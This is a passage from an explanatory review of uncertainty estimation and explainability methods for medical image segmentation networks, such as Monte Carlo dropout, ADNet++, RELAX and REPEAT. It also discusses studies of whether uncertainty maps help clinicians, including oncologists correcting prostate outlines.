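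$$\tilde{\mu}_t = \begin{cases}\mu_t & \text{if } \sigma_t < \frac{1}{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T}\sigma_u\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In one patient with an infection after surgery, several parts of the C-reactive protein curve looked relevant before filtering, but only the rise around day 13 remained afterward. This makes medical sense because C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, typically rises again in infected patients after an initial fall.

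The threshold is relative, though. If every standard deviation doubled, the filter would keep the same points, so it can't detect when a whole explanation is unreliable. The authors measured relevance accuracy only for the ensemble's unfiltered average. They showed the filter only in examples, although they could have used the synthetic data to test whether it removes more irrelevant points than relevant ones.

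### ADNet++: uncertainty without dropout layers

The group returned to segmentation in *ADNet++* (Hansen, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Kampffmeyer and Jenssen. The method outlines abdominal organs and parts of the heart in three-dimensional scans when only a few labelled examples are available. An encoder turns each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) into a list of features. The method averages the features of all voxels labelled "liver" in an example scan to get a liver prototype, then labels voxels in a new scan as liver if their features are similar enough to the prototype.

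To get uncertainty, ADNet++ leaves out a random half of the labelled voxels when it computes the average. Ten repetitions give ten slightly different prototypes and ten predictions. The encoder runs only once and needs no dropout layers. The uncertainty of a voxel is the entropy of its average prediction:

$$U = -\sum_c \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c$$

Unlike the standard deviation in the polyp maps, this measure is also high when every repetition gives even odds.

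However, the ten prototypes probably differ very little. If an organ has 10,000 labelled voxels, the average over a random half typically deviates from the full average by only about 1% of the spread between voxels. Most of the uncertainty would then already be present in a single prediction. The version of the paper in Hansen's doctoral thesis doesn't compare the uncertainty from ten prototypes with that from a single prediction. It does show that accuracy falls as more uncertain voxels are included, much like precision in the polyp experiment.

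ADNet++ also uses the uncertainty to correct the outline. A separate algorithm divides the scan into supervoxels, which are small regions of similar brightness that tend to follow visible edges. The features *F* of each voxel then move towards the average *μ* of its supervoxel:

$$F' = (1-U)\,F + U\mu$$

A voxel with an uncertainty of 0.1 moves a tenth of the way, and one with 0.8 moves most of the way. Uncertain voxels, which are mostly at organ borders, therefore depend more on visible edges.

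Hansen and colleagues report that the mean Dice score rose by 5.2 and 5.1 percentage points on two abdominal datasets and by 2.8 on a heart dataset. The abstract gives the significance level as p < 0.5, which is almost certainly a misprint for p < 0.05. An earlier manuscript of the paper, included in Hansen (2022), *Leveraging Supervoxels for Medical Image Volume Segmentation With Limited Supervision*, has p < 0.05 throughout.

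The manuscript reports gains of 5.2 points on one abdominal dataset and 3.1 points on the heart dataset. The mean score rose in all five test splits of each dataset. If improvement and decline were equally likely, the chance of five improvements would be 1 in 32, or about 0.03, so even this crude check gives a value below 0.05.

The manuscript also reports the effect of each change separately. On the abdominal scans, the Dice score was 75.8 for the older method, 76.3 after a change that stops organs from overlapping, and 81.0 with the supervoxel correction. The score was also 81.0 when Hansen moved every voxel by the same fixed proportion and found the best proportion by trial. The supervoxels therefore account for most of the improvement. The uncertainty map adds almost no accuracy, but it removes the need to search for the best proportion, which requires labelled data.

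### From RELAX to REPEAT

Two further methods explain representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image before any classification. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) hides parts of the image with random masks and measures how similar the representation stays to the original. A pixel is important if the similarity tends to be high when that pixel is visible, and its importance is uncertain if the similarity varies a lot from mask to mask. RELAX needs no gradients, so it avoids the ReLU rule that makes guided backpropagation suspect.

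The method needs many masks. The authors use 3,000 and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. By their formula, the error is only guaranteed to stay below 0.03 at that probability, and a bound of 0.01 would require about 26,500 masks.

Wickstrøm and colleagues, with Jenssen as last author, released REPEAT in December 2024 to address a problem with all the group's earlier uncertainty estimates for importance maps. A standard deviation measures how much a pixel's score varies, but a user wants to know whether the pixel is important. If scores above 2 count as important, pixels scoring 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 are both certainly important, although the second score varies far more.

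The objection applies to Monte Carlo guided backpropagation too. Compare the unsteady fold pixel from the earlier example with a new invented pixel on a polyp's edge:

| Pixel | Gradients | Standard deviation | Rounds above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp edge | 4, 9, 5, 11, 6 | 2.6 | 5 of 5 |
| Fold | 0, 5, 0, 6, 1 | 2.6 | 2 of 5 |

The standard deviation doesn't distinguish the polyp edge from the fold, even though only the edge is important in every map. REPEAT makes ten importance maps with RELAX, marks each pixel in each map as important or not, and estimates the probability *p* that the pixel is important. The uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for the polyp edge and 0.24 for the fold.

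The published formula weakens this idea because, before averaging, it multiplies each "important" result by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map. If the highest score in every round were 14, the polyp edge would get *p* = 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.25, the maximum, while the fold would get only 0.13, so the two would be ranked in the wrong order. RELAX scores are probably close enough together for this to matter little, but it could matter a great deal with guided gradients, where a few pixels can score far higher than the rest.

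Wickstrøm and colleagues tested the uncertainty maps on 1,000 everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, with an image network called ResNet50:

| Method | Randomisation score | Complexity | Detection of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | −0.23 | 10.41 | 0.782 |
| RELAX | −0.08 | 10.82 | 0.000 |
| REPEAT | 0.48 | 9.97 | 1.000 |

Only REPEAT has a positive randomisation score. Complexity is the entropy of the uncertainty across the image, and lower is better. RELAX's complexity is close to the maximum for a 224×224 image, which is ln(50,176), or 10.82. Its uncertainty is therefore spread almost evenly over the whole picture, which gives a user very little information.

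The last column measures whether unfamiliar satellite images get higher uncertainty than the photographs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RELAX scored zero because it consistently gave the unfamiliar images lower uncertainty. REPEAT can fail in the same way. It scored 0.001 with another network, a vision transformer, when the unfamiliar images were small pictures of clothing. The authors suspect that the black backgrounds, which REPEAT rates as certainly unimportant, lowered the uncertainty.

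The experiments did not test the polyp method directly, because they used natural images and explained representations, with no segmentation networks. For guided backpropagation, the authors applied dropout to the input image and left the network unchanged, so the −0.23 is not a result for Monte Carlo guided backpropagation. Their only criticism of the 2020 method by name is that it is restrictive, because it requires a network with dropout.

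### Monte Carlo dropout today

Monte Carlo dropout remains common in medical segmentation. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation*, a review of research up to February 2025, Ziaee and Ovens (2026) describe it as a simple, practical choice when there is time for repeated passes, but warn that it is only an approximation and can represent the uncertainty in the weights poorly. Deep ensembles require training and storing several networks, but in their assessment commonly give strong uncertainty estimates and better-calibrated probabilities (predictions made with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time).

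They conclude that no method is best everywhere. Their ratings are qualitative and they did not grade the studies' quality, so the preference for ensembles summarizes common findings rather than a measured ranking.

They advise choosing a method according to its use. Methods that need only one pass suit real-time work, which would include live colonoscopy, while ensembles suit safety-critical analysis done afterwards, such as reading capsule endoscopy images. They also recommend scoring an uncertainty map by how many of the wrong pixels it flags and how many of the flagged pixels are wrong. The polyp article's precision and recall curves are similar, but they measure how well the network finds polyp pixels rather than how well the map finds errors.

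## Do clinicians need these outputs, and do they help?

Jenssen and his co-authors added the maps because they expected physicians to need them. Tests on networks and images can't show whether physicians need them.

### The argument from physicians' needs

Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that a trustworthy decision support system should report its uncertainty along with its recommendations, because a physician's decision can be fatal. In their example, a physician choosing between several plausible drugs has to weigh how likely each is to turn out well. A neural network's recommendation alone doesn't give her that information.

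It should also show what influenced the prediction, so that she can compare it with medical knowledge. The authors cite a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a network that diagnosed disease from X-rays. The network had learned to rely on metal tokens rather than signs of disease in the images, and its precision dropped considerably on images without tokens. Testing it on more images with tokens would not have revealed the problem.

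In their 2018 workshop paper, Wickstrøm and his co-authors make the stronger claim that most physicians will be reluctant to make a diagnosis from a single segmentation map with no sign of its uncertainty or basis. They cite no study for this and did not ask any physicians. It may well be true, but physicians act every day on laboratory values printed without a margin of error. In *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (2023), Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues make a similar claim that a lack of explainability limits the trustworthiness of systems that search for similar liver scans.

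The drug example only partly fits colonoscopy. A physician who sees a doubtful outline during a live examination can move the camera closer, so a false alarm usually takes only a few seconds to check. A missed polyp can do much more harm, and the physician has no outline to question because the program didn't draw one. Weighing probabilities is more realistic when someone reviews capsule images afterwards.

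The X-ray example is a better argument for giving importance maps to developers than to physicians. A developer can look through hundreds of maps and notice that the same token is bright in many of them, while a physician sees one patient at a time. Testing the network at another hospital could also reveal a problem, but not its cause.

Kampffmeyer gives a more practical reason in *Webinar*, ehealthresearch.no's notice for a talk on explainable AI. If a program marks where in a radiological image it detects pneumonia or a broken bone, health professionals can check that area themselves. This is a good reason to add a map to a program that only names a disease. But a segmentation network already outlines polyps, so an importance map has to show something more to be useful.

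The authors' argument combines three claims: clinicians want these outputs, the outputs faithfully reflect the network, and they improve decisions. The claims are separate, because a physician might want a misleading map or ignore an accurate one. It is still unknown whether the polyp importance maps are faithful, because nobody has reported a randomisation test for them.

### What clinicians say they want

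The group's later work cites *What Clinicians Want* (2019), in which Tonekaboni and colleagues asked clinicians in intensive care and emergency medicine what would make them trust a prediction model. The clinicians wanted to know which patient data had driven a prediction and how certain it was. This supports the general argument that clinicians need these outputs, but these clinicians were not segmenting images.

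Two studies from 2024 are closer to segmentation. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) summarises both. De Biase, Ziegfeld and colleagues gave oncologists an interactive map of tumour probability. The oncologists found it intuitive and time-saving, and preferred it to a single fixed contour. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues found that oncologists and radiation therapists preferred maps that divide voxels into certain and uncertain over maps with a continuous scale.

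The polyp maps use a continuous color scale, from dark blue to bright green. A two-level version would be easy to make, but someone would have to choose the threshold. With only ten passes, many pixels near the threshold could fall above it in one run and below it in the next.

There is less evidence for the digestive tract. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) examined three explanation methods for a network that detects gastrointestinal abnormalities, and argue that gastroenterologists can give valuable feedback on such explanations.

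### Uncertainty maps in prostate radiotherapy

Rogowski and colleagues also ran their own experiment, to their knowledge the first to examine how segmentation uncertainty affects oncologists' behaviour in a clinical setting. The task was to outline the prostate, which the radiation should hit, and the rectum, which it should spare.

For each organ, the researchers trained ten networks on overlapping subsets of MRI scans from 434 patients. They used the standard deviation of the ten outputs as the uncertainty map, much as in a deep ensemble. Four oncologists, with 7 to 18 years of experience, then corrected the outlines for 35 other patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again, this time with the uncertainty map as a coloured overlay.

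| Oncologist | Median time per patient without map | Change with map | Confidence in prostate outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (estimate) | None (estimate) | 0.45 |
| C | 4.5 min | −0.7 min | 0.41 |
| D | 7.0 min | −1.0 min | 0.35 |
| E | 6.0 min | −2.0 min | 0.56 |

The last column compares the oncologists' ratings of their own confidence. It gives the probability that a randomly chosen rating made with the map is higher than one made without it, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no change. Only D's decrease and E's increase in confidence are statistically significant. D did not find the map helpful but still worked faster with it. The other three oncologists found it helpful.

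The map also changed where the oncologists made corrections. In the prostate scans, they edited 50% fewer voxels in regions with an uncertainty below 0.1, but there was no clear trend for the rectum. The map's main effect was apparently to reassure the oncologists about the more certain areas, although Rogowski and colleagues had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain ones.

Fewer corrections are an improvement only if the network was right in the places left uncorrected. The researchers compared the corrected outlines with each other and with the network's outline, but not with an independent reference. In one case, an oncologist's prostate outline had a Dice score of 0.91 against the network's outline when the oncologist worked without the map, and 0.98 when the oncologist used it. The first correction may have been unnecessary, or the oncologist may have left an error uncorrected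 the second time.

Even the time savings are uncertain. The session with the map always came second, so the oncologists may have been faster partly because of practice. Rogowski and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not measure how much an oncologist's outlines vary from day to day without a map.

The reassurance could be more dangerous in colonoscopy. The prostate networks were already good, and the oncologists' first corrections changed their outlines little (median Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99 against the originals). The polyp networks missed far more, and on the EndoScene test set the polyp pixels they missed were not noticeably more uncertain than the rest. A polyp that the network confidently misses is in a dark part of the uncertainty map, where a reassured physician would look less carefully.

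A better trial would give each physician half the cases with the map and half without, in random order, and have independent experts grade the results. It should include cases where the network is confidently wrong, because reassurance does harm in those cases.

### Turning a map into a decision

The oncologists had to decide for themselves what the colours meant for their work. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) criticises research that produces uncertainty maps without specifying what a clinician should do with them. He proposes explicit rules for which pixels to accept and which to pass to a human. One rule gives each pixel the score

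$$s = u \cdot (1-c)$$

where *u* is its uncertainty and *c* the network's confidence in its label. Pixels with high scores go to the human. The rule saves effort on pixels whose predictions vary but stay well away from even odds. Like the polyp maps, it misses pixels that get even odds in every pass.

Maganti tested his rules on images of blood vessels in the retina. With the best combination, setting aside 25% of the pixels for human review lowered the error rate among the rest by about 80%. The rule above lowered it by 55% with 12% of the pixels set aside. No clinician took part, so these figures measure how well the rules select errors but not how many of them a person would correct. In a 224×224 polyp image, 25% is 12,544 pixels, which is a lot to check even if they form a few connected regions.

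He also compared Monte Carlo dropout with test-time augmentation, which flips or rotates the image and measures how much the predictions differ. Test-time augmentation with six versions of the image identified wrong pixels better than 30 dropout passes (0.881 against 0.722, where 0.5 is chance) and took less than a third of the time. But his network had dropout only near its output, so the gap might differ for FCN-8, which has dropout much deeper in the network. Test-time augmentation would be easy to try on the polyp networks because it needs no dropout layers or retraining.

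### Do explanations correct misplaced trust?

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, explain the uncertainty itself. Their method tries to reconstruct the input from the network's internal features. Parts that it reconstructs badly count as uncertain, especially if they also matter to the prediction:

$$\text{uncertainty} = \sum_j |x_j - \hat{x}_j|\,\omega_j$$

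Here *x* is the input, *x̂* its reconstruction and *ω* the importance of each part. Each term of the sum shows how much one part contributes. Monte Carlo guided backpropagation, by contrast, estimates how stable a pixel's importance is but does not show why the prediction is uncertain.

One of their examples is a 71-year-old man whom a screening model wrongly classified as having lung cancer. The entry "Smoker: yes" contributed most to the uncertainty. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that one would need to know how much he smoked. The explanation led to a question a physician could ask the patient, whereas a red patch on a polyp map doesn't suggest such an obvious next step.

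Wang and colleagues then tested explanations on five medical experts, who judged nine classifications of blood cells. Three classifications were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw the image, the prediction and an uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed. They then saw the explanation and reported whether it had changed their confidence.

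The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses, despite the uncertainty scores. However, half of these responses concerned cases chosen because the score was low, so the score was misleading. There was also no group without scores, so the result shows that scores don't prevent misplaced trust, but not whether they reduce it. Even if all 30 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this rate would run from about 25% to 58%.

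Adding explanations mostly helped. Experts' confidence tended to rise for correct predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four of 15 responses the experts became more confident in the wrong answer. They said the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. The authors present this as a partial defence of the method, but an explanation that agrees with what the expert already thinks can also make a wrong prediction more convincing.

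The experts did not give a new diagnosis after seeing the explanation, so the study measured confidence rather than decisions. They always saw the explanation second and knew they would have to say whether it had affected them.

### The case against relying on explanations

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods can't reliably tell a clinician whether an individual prediction is right. A heat map shows where a network responded, but not what it responded to there. People tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, including on data from other places, as a more direct way to establish trust. They still consider explanations useful for developing and auditing models.

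This objection applies to the polyp maps. If a polyp is bright on an importance map, the network may have responded to its rim, its colour or a reflection on its surface. A physician who identifies polyps by their rim could easily conclude that the network does too.

One reply is that showing how uncertain an explanation is should curb this false confidence. Fan (2025) points out in *Position Paper* that explanation methods usually don't indicate how reliable their explanations are, and Wang and colleagues, including Fan, warn that explanations without uncertainty can lead to misguided trust. On a polyp map, a physician would know from a red patch not to read much into that region. But a green patch encourages more trust than an ordinary importance map does, and that trust is misplaced if the green only reflects edges in the image.

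The case for uncertainty maps is stronger than the case for importance maps. Validation can show that a network is right 95% of the time, but a physician looking at one image still doesn't know whether it is among the other 5%. An uncertainty map at least addresses that problem, and researchers can check it against expert outlines, which they can't do with an importance map.

### The research centre's aims

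Uncertainty and explainability remain central to Jenssen's work, and his university page lists his 2026 talk on explainable AI and uncertainty estimation. He spoke about analysing patient records for quality assurance in *Kunstig intelligens i helsetjenesten*, a conference talk in November 2019. In 2024 he wrote a popular article with Wickstrøm and Bjørklund, *Slik kan kunstig intelligens hjelpe legene*, on how AI can help doctors. The Norwegian parliament's health committee invited him to give a talk, *Stortinget*, on the same subject.

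Visual Intelligence's *Annual Report 2021*, which Jenssen co-edited, lists four research challenges: limited training data, context and dependencies, confidence and uncertainty, and reliability and interpretability. The centre's partner, the Norwegian Computing Center (NR), lists essentially the same four on its current page.

The annual report describes dropout, the technique behind the polyp maps, as a source of "measures of variability, but not a statistically sound quantification of uncertainty". It also records that the centre's partners, which include hospitals and companies, asked for ways to quantify the uncertainty of importance maps. This is some evidence of demand, though from organisations rather than practising physicians.

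The centre also reported early work on two problems from the polyp papers. One project combined approximate Bayesian inference with gradient-based explanations for breast cancer detection, and explored how to display the results usefully for doctors. Another used explanations to check whether differences between hospitals' chest X-rays influenced a network's predictions, as the metal tokens did in the study by Zech and colleagues. The centre planned to use medical images in its next comparison of uncertainty methods for importance maps, and suggested asking experts for feedback.
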